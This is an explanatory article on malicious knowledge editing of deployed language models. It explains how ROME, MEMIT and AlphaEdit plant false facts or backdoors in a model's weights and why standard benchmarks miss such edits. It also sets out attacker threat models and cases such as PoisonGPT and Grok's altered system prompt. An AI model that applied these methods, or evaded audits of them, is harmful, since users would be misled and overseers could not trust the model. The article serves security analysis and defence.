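# Malicious knowledge editing of deployed language models: who could do it, how many edits, and with what effect

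## What is a malicious model edit, and how does it work?

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a chosen fact in a language model after training. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model that has learned the usual facts gives "Paris" the highest probability. Retraining a model from scratch each time a fact goes out of date is far too expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to replace the outdated fact and leave everything else unchanged.

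A malicious model edit is a knowledge edit that someone makes to plant a falsehood or a bias in a language model without its users' knowledge. Methods for updating outdated facts in a model can also replace true facts with false ones. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, the method on which much of the later work builds, and warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) called this misuse an "editing attack" and began to measure it. Malicious edits matter most in deployed models, which people already use, either by downloading and running them or through a company's service.

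Almost everything known about such edits comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which are small by current commercial standards. The mathematics below does not depend on model size, but the measured success rates might.

### A fact as a triple

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, so that the model completes the sentence with "Rome" instead. Each changed fact counts as one edit. Chen and colleagues write an edit as e = (s, r, o, o\*), where o is the old object and o\* the new one.

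In this notation, a malicious edit is the same operation as an honest one. They differ only in the truth of o\* and the intent behind the edit. CounterFact, the standard test set for editing methods, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, consists of 21,919 records whose new objects are deliberately false. They chose falsehoods because a model initially gives them a low probability, which makes them harder to insert than facts that already have a fairly high probability. Much of the research on correcting models has therefore measured how well methods insert falsehoods.

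A malicious editor also wants to go unnoticed. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for malicious editing, assumes an attacker who chooses the content of the edits, has no access to the original training data, and wants the model to behave normally on unrelated questions. The suite also covers the related problem of edits that weaken a model's refusal to produce harmful material, but the concern here is planted falsehoods and biases.

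A triple has a direction, so what a person would call one lie can take several edits. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If an attacker edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a user who asks which landmarks Rome has may well still get a list without the tower.

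### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to every vector, and the model uses the last vector to compute the probabilities of the next token. Numbers called weights determine what each layer adds. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone changes them, as an edit does.

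A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "Tower" can reflect that "Eiffel" came before it. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately, using two weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that convert one vector into another by multiplying and adding. The first matrix and a simple non-linear function turn the token's vector into an intermediate vector, and the second matrix turns that into the layer's contribution.

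Locate-then-edit methods treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The intermediate vector is the key k, which represents the subject, and the product Wk is the value v, which encodes what the model has learned about that subject. For example, the key for the Eiffel Tower produces a value that, among many other effects, pushes later layers towards "Paris". All the key-value pairs share the same numbers in W instead of having separate entries, and this causes most of the problems with editing.

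The evidence for this picture comes from an experiment that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They ran a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. When they separated the two parts of the layer at that position, the feed-forward network accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

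Researchers dispute whether such tracing shows where to make an edit. The subtitle of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) refers to "surprising differences" between localization and editing. The dispute matters little to an attacker, who only needs a layer where edits work. Meng and colleagues also found such layers by trial. They edited GPT-2 XL at every layer in turn, and the edits carried over best to new wordings when made near the 18th layer.

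### Four families of method

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing that editing poses serious safety risks, groups editing methods by where they put the new fact. Separating out the methods that work only through the input gives four families.

Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculate a change to one or a few chosen weight matrices and add it to them. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, first train a second network to output weight changes, which then converts each requested fact into an update within seconds. External-memory methods, such as SERAC and GRACE, leave the original weights unchanged, keep the new facts in a separate store, and send relevant questions there. In-context editing puts the new "fact" into the model's input, for instance as a sentence before the user's question, sometimes with worked examples of how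 to use it.

The boundaries between these families are not entirely settled. Mao and colleagues classify a method called WISE as in-context editing, while Youssef and colleagues classify it as external memory. For a defender, the useful distinction is whether a method alters the original weights. A locate-then-edit change leaves the model's parameter count and speed unchanged, so a user can't notice the edit from either. An external memory adds a component, and an in-context edit lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying the text. Among the misuse studies that Youssef and colleagues collected, ROME and the in-context method IKE appeared most often, which they attribute to the little computing power these methods need.

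### ROME, step by step

To make an edit with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the user supplies the start of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the desired ending, "Rome". The user also chooses beforehand which layer to edit in each model. The default for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, is layer 6.

The program first computes the key, k. It puts about 50 random snippets of text in front of "Eiffel Tower", one at a time, runs the model on each result, and records the intermediate vector in the chosen layer at the last token of the name. The vector shifts a little depending on the words before the name, so the program averages the recorded vectors to get k.

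The program next computes the new value, v\*, without changing any weights. It replaces the feed-forward network's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector in small steps to make "Rome" more probable, until the model predicts it with confidence. The adjustments also aim to keep the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original, so that the edit changes the location the model gives for the Eiffel Tower but not its description of the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

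The last step writes the pair into the matrix. In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, the program adds to W the update

ΔW = (v\* − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Wk is the value that the matrix currently returns for the Eiffel Tower, so v\* − Wk is the change needed in that value. kᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column. Multiplying a column by a row gives a full table of numbers, which can be added to the matrix. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for k. When ΔW is multiplied by k, the fraction cancels and leaves v\* − Wk.

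The remaining term, C, accounts for all the other facts. Since nobody has a list of the keys that a model uses, the program runs ordinary Wikipedia text through the model, collects the keys that occur in the chosen layer, and combines them in a matrix, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the collected keys. C records how strongly these keys point in each direction. Its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the update away from directions where they are strong and towards those where they are weak. Of all the changes to W that return v\* for k, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, as measured by total squared error.

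Once k and v\* are known, the edit takes only a few matrix multiplications and no further training. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, the update is the product of one column and one row, a pattern that an auditor can look for. The method is not specific to GPT models, because any matrix that multiplies a vector can serve as a memory in this sense. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same steps to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

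### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism and its side effects. Let the memory be

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

where the inner brackets are the rows, and let C be the identity matrix, which changes nothing when one multiplies by it. The formula then shortens to (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Say the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0). The matrix returns (2, 0), which stands for "Paris". The attacker wants (0, 2), which stands for "Rome". The missing correction is (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2), and kᵀk is 1, so

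ΔW = [[−2, 0], [2, 0]]

and the edited matrix is [[0, 0], [2, 1]]. It returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as ordered.

The edit can also change the output for other subjects. Suppose one has the key (0, 1), at a right angle to the Eiffel Tower's. The old and new matrices both return (0, 1) for it. Another has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. The old matrix returned (1.2, 0.8) for it, leaning towards Paris, but the new one returns (0, 2), exactly the vector for Rome. This change was unintended, and it happened because the edit alters the output for any key that overlaps with the edited one.

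This causes side effects. Real keys have thousands of entries, so far more subjects can have keys that barely overlap. But similar subjects still tend to have similar keys, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower should be more likely to change what the model says about other Paris monuments than about the boiling point of water.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact. To write many, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT. It stacks the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K and the missing corrections in a matrix R, and computes one joint update:

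ΔW = RKᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The derivation finds the matrix that minimizes the total squared error over the old and new facts together. It assumes that training had already made W the best matrix for the old facts alone. Subtracting the equation for the old facts from the equation for all the facts leaves ΔW(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and multiplying on the right by the inverse of C + KKᵀ gives the formula.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as a strict condition, while MEMIT balances fitting the new fact against preserving the old ones. In the toy memory, with the same numbers and C the identity, MEMIT's formula gives [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], half of ROME's update. The Eiffel Tower's key now returns (1, 1), midway between Paris and Rome, and the damage to the overlapping key is also halved. The scale of C affects MEMIT's update but cancels out in ROME's. MEMIT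 multiplies its Wikipedia statistics by a factor λ, typically 15,000, and a larger λ preserves the old facts better but fits the new ones less closely.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first computes what the model's internal vector should be after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order so that each contributes a roughly equal share of the change, recomputing the keys at each layer because every edit alters the input to the next. These two techniques let Meng and colleagues insert thousands of facts at once.

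AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, starts from the complaint that MEMIT only weighs old facts against new ones and guarantees the old ones nothing. It adds a filter. From 100,000 Wikipedia triples the program computes the sampled keys K₀ and finds the directions that these keys leave unused. Mathematicians call the set of such directions a null space. A projection matrix P strips from any update everything that lies outside it. In the simplest case, with no earlier edits to protect, the formula becomes

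ΔW = RKᵀP (KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Since P sends every sampled key to zero, so does the update, and the edited matrix returns for each of them precisely what it returned before. A further term in the full version protects facts from earlier rounds of editing.

If the overlapping key from the toy example, (0.6, 0.8), is on the protected list, the update can only use the direction (0.8, −0.6). Turning Paris fully into Rome then requires dropping the I, a term that damps the change, and the update becomes [[−2, 1.5], [2, −1.5]]. The Eiffel Tower's key now returns (0, 2), and the protected key still returns (1.2, 0.8), as it did before the attack. But the key (0, 1), which ROME's edit had left unchanged, now returns (1.5, −0.5) instead of (0, 1), so the disturbance has moved to an unprotected key. Two dimensions greatly exaggerate the effect, but in larger spaces, too, the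 guarantee covers only the sampled keys and does not extend to keys that point in other directions.

In practice, even that guarantee is approximate. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the protection depends on having the right token and module, and that the program computes P only once, from a fixed sample. They reproduced AlphaEdit's main success rates on the original models but found that its advantage carried over unevenly to newer ones.

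*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as versions of one objective with two adjustable settings, one for fidelity to the new facts and one for fidelity to the old. The method becomes ROME as the first setting increases without limit and AlphaEdit as the second does, while MEMIT uses finite values of both.

### Batch and sequential edits

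Edits can be made in a batch or sequentially, and the distinction matters a good deal for counting them. In batch editing, the program computes all the edits together and applies them in one update. In sequential editing, it makes them one after another, each on a matrix that the previous edits have already changed. Many experiments combine the two methods. For example, Suresh and Hariharan, following the AlphaEdit protocol, make 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

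The toy memory shows why making edits one after another differs from solving for them together. Suppose that after the ROME edit, the attacker notices the damage to (0.6, 0.8) and uses a second ROME edit to restore its output to (1.2, 0.8). The repair succeeds, but it writes along the shared direction again, which moves the output for the Eiffel Tower's key from (0, 2) to (0.72, 1.28), part of the way back to Paris. Solving for both outputs together gives the same matrix as the projection above, and both keys produce exactly the intended outputs.

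Sequential edits thus interfere with one another in a way that a joint solution avoids, and Liu and colleagues report that the usual sequential methods degrade a model much sooner than batches do. They also derive a sequential rule that avoids this gap by keeping a running summary of the keys already used. After each edit, it produces the same matrix, apart from rounding errors, as one batch of all the edits so far. A developer who keeps a model up to date has little choice but to edit in sequence as news arrives, whereas an attacker who has drawn up a list of falsehoods beforehand can submit it as a single batch.

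### How researchers score an edit

Four measures recur throughout the literature. For the edit (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) they could look like this:

| Measure | Example question | Answer that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Generalization | Where would a visitor go to see the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Portability | Where does the Iron Lady, Gustave Eiffel's tower, stand? | Rome |
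| Locality | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris, as before |

Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the planted answer to the standard question. Generalization is the share for which it also gives that answer when the question is reworded, and portability is the share for which the answer carries over to related questions. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. An attacker wants all four to be high. Locality matters because people would soon notice if the model placed every monument in Rome.

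Papers can use different tests to decide whether an edit is effective, which matters when comparing their figures. On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. An edit from "Paris" to "Rome" would pass even if the model gave "Rome" 3 per cent, "Paris" 2 per cent and some third word 40 per cent. *EAMET* (2025), which presents a method for mass editing, applies a stricter test on another dataset, requiring the new object to be the most probable answer. Chen and colleagues count the share of responses that match the planted answer in meaning, which is closer to what a user would see. Edits that succeed on the sentence used to make them can do less well when people ask natural questions and the model answers freely, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

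Portability covers the widest range of tests. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it because rewording alone showed too little about whether a model can use a new fact. The easiest version gives the subject another name, as in the table. A harder version tests whether the model can work out a consequence of the edit. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a model edited to name a new US president, which should then also give the right party for that president. For the tower, a similar question would be which country it stands in. Scores from these two versions measure different things, and a high score on alias questions is not evidence that the model uses a planted falsehood in its reasoning.

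Measured locality depends heavily on which unrelated facts one tests. Meng and colleagues observed that zsRE, an older question-answering test set, draws its control questions at random from a huge range of facts and so detects little damage. CounterFact instead asks about neighbours, meaning subjects that shared the old object, such as other things in Paris. In the toy example, these are the subjects most likely to have overlapping keys. A defender who checks a suspect model with general-knowledge questions is running a test much like zsRE, and should expect to miss much of the damage.

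### What sets an edit apart

Fine-tuning, data poisoning and prompt manipulation can also change what a model says. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, typically hundreds or more where ROME needs one, and the training process determines how the weights change. The line between fine-tuning and editing is not sharp, and Chen and colleagues count fine-tuning a single layer on a single fact as one of their editing methods. In data poisoning, the attacker slips false texts into the material that a developer will train on, and the developer's own training then writes the falsehood into the weights. A manipulated prompt changes only the model's input in a given exchange, and its effect ends when the text is removed.

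In-context editing has the same limitation because it is technically a prompt manipulated to replace a single fact. It counts as an editing method because researchers score it with the same measures and because it can be very effective, but it leaves no altered weights for an inspector to find.

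## Who could edit a deployed model, and what checks would they meet?

An attacker who can change a model's weights can alter the answers for everyone who uses that copy, while one who controls only the input has to keep supplying the false text. The harm a malicious edit can do therefore depends first on what the attacker can access. Security researchers use a threat model to briefly describe an attacker and the defences in place. For malicious editing, a threat model needs to cover the attacker's access to the model, the knowledge the edit requires, the attacker's goal, and the checks the edit must pass before it affects users.

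| Attacker | Access | Knowledge needed | Likely goal | Checks in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republisher of an open-weight model | Their own copy of the weights | Public editing code | Mislead whoever downloads the copy | The hosting site's rules; the downloader's choice of source |
| Intruder into a model repository or file-conversion service | Files that people already trust | Editing code and a way into the service | Mislead the existing users of a known model | The site's security; the owner's review; file hashes |
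| Insider at a developer or hosting company | Weights before release or in service | The company's systems and procedures | Mislead all users of a commercial service | Access limits; a colleague's approval; release tests |
| Intruder on the serving machine | The running copy | How the company runs the model | Mislead one company's customers | Network security; hash checks when the model loads |
| Someone who can alter only a closed model's input | Text on its way to the model | How to write a persuasive prompt | Mislead users whose messages pass through their hands | Review of prompts; users who notice |

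Differences in knowledge matter less among these attackers than one might expect. ROME needs the weights, some ordinary text and one example of the new fact, and none of these is secret for an open-weight model. Youssef and colleagues argue that someone with limited programming skill could use EasyEdit and FastEdit, two free software libraries that come with worked code examples. It is harder to get the edited copy into use and past anyone who might inspect it.

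### A republished copy: PoisonGPT

The republisher has the easiest access of the five, because anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a company that works on proving where AI models come from, demonstrated this on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets and is a common place to publish them. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited a model and then published it under a misleading name.

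They started from GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and made a single ROME edit with "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and "Yuri Gagarin" as the new object. Gagarin was the first human in space, but Neil Armstrong was the first on the moon. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Gagarin, and it answered a different question correctly. Since a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, it might still have described Armstrong as the first man on the moon if asked about him by name.

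Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to a Hugging Face account called EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI. They imagined a school that wants a chatbot for history lessons, downloads the wrong copy, and passes the false answer on to its students. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account, so the trick relied on someone misreading or mistyping the name. Huynh and Hardouin conceded that the impersonation was easy to defend against and described it as an optional step.

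Huynh and Hardouin's more serious claim was about screening. A hosting site could test every model before listing it, so they ran the original and edited models through ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 per cent, so a site that set a pass mark on this test would have treated the two models alike. But a test of hateful language was never likely to catch an edit about the moon landing, and the similar scores reveal little about what else the edit disturbed. Huynh and Hardouin gave no figures for rephrased questions, or for neighbouring facts such as who else walked on the moon. They showed that a model with one planted falsehood can pass a standard benchmark, but they would need tests of factual knowledge to support their broader claim that evaluation can hardly detect ROME's changes at all.

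Hugging Face disabled the repository in response to Mithril's public admission that the model was malicious. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The fake page stated that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood.

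Daniel Huynh, who was also Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He thought it "rather unlikely" that anyone had used it in a product or had reached it by accidentally dropping the "h". He had exchanged messages with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned the plan, because he considered the model a harmless teaching example.

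Mithril also had a commercial interest, as its article invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a planned tool for proving which data and code produced a model. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that Mithril's framing worked "as an advertisement for their company". She thought the demonstration really showed how little outsiders know about training data, and that Hugging Face's existing procedures would limit the reach of such an attack. But she agreed that current ways of examining a model can miss critical parts of its behaviour.

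Neither side claimed that the model had misled anyone, and both agreed that the origin of models was a real problem. Tousignant proposed open documentation of training data, verifiably linked to the model. The link matters because ROME adds nothing to the training data. An accurate account of how EleutherAI trained GPT-J could have appeared beside the edited weights without exposing the edit.

Criminals have since used the lookalike route. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked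 the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated.

These attackers faked popularity to avoid PoisonGPT's problem of attracting very few users. They told visitors to their page to run an added script, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers, but they didn't plant a fact. Stolen passwords are worth money straight away, while a planted falsehood is useful only if the attacker gains from people believing it. Malicious editing is therefore probably more attractive for politics, propaganda or damaging a competitor than for ordinary theft.

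### Files that people already trust

An intruder who alters the files of a well-known model can reach its existing users without publishing a lookalike. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes one way to gain access, which the company's researchers demonstrated in 2024. Many older model files use the Pickle format, and these files can contain code that runs when someone opens them. Hugging Face therefore developed Safetensors, a format that stores only the weights, and offered an online service to convert old files. After each conversion, an official bot sent the model's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

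The service had to open the original file to convert it, so a specially prepared file could run its own code on the service. HiddenLayer's team showed that an intruder could have stolen the bot's credentials and sent altered models to any repository in the bot's name. The intruder could also have stayed inside the service and altered models as people converted them. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, so an owner might receive a pull request they hadn't asked for.

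HiddenLayer's researchers report that they stopped once they had confirmed the flaw and took no malicious action on Hugging Face's systems. They infer the possible scale of an attack from the trust people placed in the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google had accepted one of these for an image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. The researchers detected no sign of tampering in that model. The flaw gave an intruder the opportunity to alter weights, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

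The main check on this route is the owner's review, which works poorly for weights. A person can read a changed sentence in a document but can't judge a file of several billion numbers by eye. As HiddenLayer notes, comparing two versions of a model requires a program. The conversion service rejected any file whose size differed from the original by more than 1 per cent, but a locate-then-edit change leaves the size the same. Safetensors doesn't help either, because it keeps out hidden code, not false facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is still a valid Safetensors file, and a malware scanner would find nothing wrong with it.

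An attacker can also reach a model's existing users by taking over an abandoned account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how this works on Hugging Face, where developers fetch models by author name and model name. When an organization deletes its account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a model under the old title. Software that still requests the old name will then fetch the new model.

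Sometimes the organization has first moved its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. But if the organization deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect. Users see no interruption, so they have no reason to check. Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of open-source projects whose code contains names that could be reused this way.

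The researchers tested the idea on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both services still listed models whose authors were no longer on Hugging Face. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them. Deploying these models gave them access to the environments the models ran in. On Vertex AI, this was a separate container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors are gone and blocks their deployment.

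In both tests, as in the Privacy Filter case, the payload was code rather than an edited fact. A model with a planted falsehood could have been distributed the same way, and it would have needed no malicious code to cause harm.

Intruders reached internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face in July 2026, but as of 16 July the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

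### Insiders and intruders at the company

A company that serves a closed model keeps its weights from outsiders, but some of its staff can access them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). The company informed the intern's university and industry bodies, denied reports of more than $10 million in damage, and said the incident had not affected its commercial operations, including its large language models. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* adds that ByteDance called the affected work a research project.

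The ByteDance case shows that a junior staff member at a large developer could get enough access to a model to disrupt its training. But sabotaging a training run is much cruder than changing one fact in a finished model, and according to ByteDance, nothing reached the public.

Unlike an outsider, an insider who made such an edit before release could deliver it to users in the official model, from the official source. Only the company's internal checks could stop the edit. The company can limit who may write to the weights, require a second person to approve every change, and confirm that the file it releases is the one that passed its tests.

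An intruder on the serving machine would act later, once the model is already answering questions. The nearest precedent is the tests on Vertex AI and Azure, in which Saraf and Balassiano reached the environment where a model runs, but they got in through their own model and did not alter anyone else's. Someone who broke in by another route would find a legitimate model running, with its weights on the machine. The company can defend against this with fairly ordinary measures. A hash check each time the model loads will catch a changed file, and regular reloading from a trusted copy will remove a change that exists only in memory. Large services also run many copies of a model at once, so an edit to one copy would reach only some of the users, and two people who asked the same question could get different answers.

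### Changing only the input

The last attacker has no access to the weights. Youssef and colleagues consider someone who intercepts a user's messages to a remote model and adds an in-context edit, so that the user receives a false answer from an unaltered model. A reseller whose app passes messages on to a commercial model would be well placed to do this. The method is bulkier than changing the weights, since by their count the in-context method IKE needs 33 examples to change one fact. It also affects only the users whose messages the attacker intercepts.

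Someone inside the company can reach many more people by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually places before every conversation with its chatbot. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X, began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

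BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee and reports xAI's admission that the change had bypassed the normal code review. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an earlier incident that February.

The Grok case is the clearest real example of someone secretly changing what a widely used chatbot tells people. In the terms researchers use for edits, the change had very poor locality. The planted message appeared in answers to unrelated questions, and users noticed the same day. They would have had much less to notice if the change had affected only questions about its own topic.

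xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can read them. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions in the published text, although they have to trust that the running system uses it. Publishing the weights of a closed model would make it an open-weight model, so a company can't offer the same kind of public check against a knowledge edit.

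### The argument that editing is a serious risk

Youssef and colleagues make the most complete case for taking malicious editing seriously. Much of their case concerns the editing methods, which are freely available, need little computing power, reliably change the chosen fact, and leave most other behaviour alone. Researchers have already used them to plant misinformation and bias, weaken a model's refusals, and install backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by certain words in the input. Youssef and colleagues imagine a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans, where an attacker who has planted a backdoor could get every application approved by including the right words.

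They also argue that sites such as Hugging Face let users republish a changed model and claim it performs better, without anyone verifying how they changed it. People expect chatbots to make mistakes, so someone who spots a planted falsehood will probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability, and the discovery may never lead to an investigation.

All the misuse that Youssef and colleagues catalogue comes from research demonstrations. Among the incidents described above, only PoisonGPT involved a fact planted in a model's weights, and it was also a demonstration. Some real attacks could have gone unrecognized if victims mistook the edits for ordinary errors. But that possibility would exist even if no attack had ever occurred, so it isn't evidence that any did. The incidents do show that outsiders and insiders have gained several of the kinds of access an editor would need.

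Youssef and colleagues also rate how malicious editing would affect four groups. Creators build models from scratch, and fine-tuners adapt existing models to a particular field. Direct users run open-weight models themselves or use them through an online interface. Indirect users read or use a model's output, often without knowing that a model produced it.

| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
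|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users | High | High | Medium |

Groups lower in the table have less technical skill and are more vulnerable. Creators know their own models well and should be safe from everyone except their own employees. Youssef and colleagues still rate the impact on creators highest, because if someone edits and republishes a creator's model, it harms the creator's reputation as well as the people who use the copy. A direct user might be a journalist who installs a model from an unreliable source because it is supposed to give better results in a specialist field. The journalist's readers are then indirect users, who can't check the model because they may not know the journalist used one.

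The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements or incident counts. The likelihood column helps a defender least because it has the same value for every group, so it doesn't indicate where an attack would come first. The vulnerability ordering is more convincing because it follows from what each group can see and check.

Youssef and colleagues also reply to three objections. One is that editing damages models too badly to be useful to an attacker. Some single ROME edits have made a model collapse, so that it no longer produces sensible text. Long sequences of edits make a model forget the earlier edits first and then much else. Youssef and colleagues answer that researchers have repaired the code that caused the collapses, and that most of the known side effects occur with locate-then-edit methods.

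The repairs are a good answer for an attacker who wants to plant one fact or a few. Whether they are enough for larger numbers of facts depends on how much damage the model can tolerate. Pointing to other methods is a weaker answer, at least for methods that leave the weights alone. An attacker who switches to an external memory or an in-context edit gives up the main attraction of editing, which is a lasting change with no visible addition to the model.

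Another objection is that most people use closed commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which a republisher can't edit. Youssef and colleagues agree, but point out that journalists and privacy-conscious organizations often prefer models they can run themselves. What a journalist writes with an edited model may reach millions of readers. Youssef and colleagues add that employees of the commercial developers could edit the closed models.

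The number of people affected depends on the route the attacker takes. Youssef and colleagues suggest that a malicious change to Llama 3, a popular open-weight model from Meta, would affect millions of people. An intruder who altered Meta's own files might reach that many. Someone who republishes an edited copy has to attract users, and the PoisonGPT page attracted a few dozen, who were probably curious researchers. Republishing, the most accessible attack, is therefore likely to reach the fewest people unless the copy offers something they want.

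The third objection is that malicious editing is nothing new, because unedited models already contain biases, repeat misinformation and may hide backdoors. Youssef and colleagues agree that these harms are not unique to editing. They reply that an edit can be more targeted, and that many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for patterns across many answers. A single false statement about one subject may not form such a pattern.

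The reply shows why a defender needs different tests for edits and for general bias. It doesn't show that editing gives an attacker abilities that fine-tuning lacks, since someone who can edit the weights can usually fine-tune them too. Editing's main advantage over fine-tuning is that it takes fewer resources.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the original model, a user can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has edited the copy since the developer computed the hash.

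Checking a model's hash is very strong protection against tampering on the way to the user, however small the edit. But the user needs to get the hash from a source the attacker doesn't control. The PoisonGPT page could have displayed a correct hash of the edited model, and every download would have matched it.

Hashes also solve the problem of abandoned names. Hugging Face records every version of a model as a commit, identified by a hash of its contents. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* passes on the advice to "pin" a model, so that software requests a particular commit instead of whatever now has the name. A stranger who registers the old name can't supply a different model under that hash, so the request fails and the developer finds out. The advice also includes keeping a copy of the model in a trusted location.

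A publisher can sign a file by using a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone who held the secret key signed exactly this file. Checking the signature would have exposed an upload that falsely claimed to come from EleutherAI, provided that EleutherAI signed its models and the user knew its real public key.

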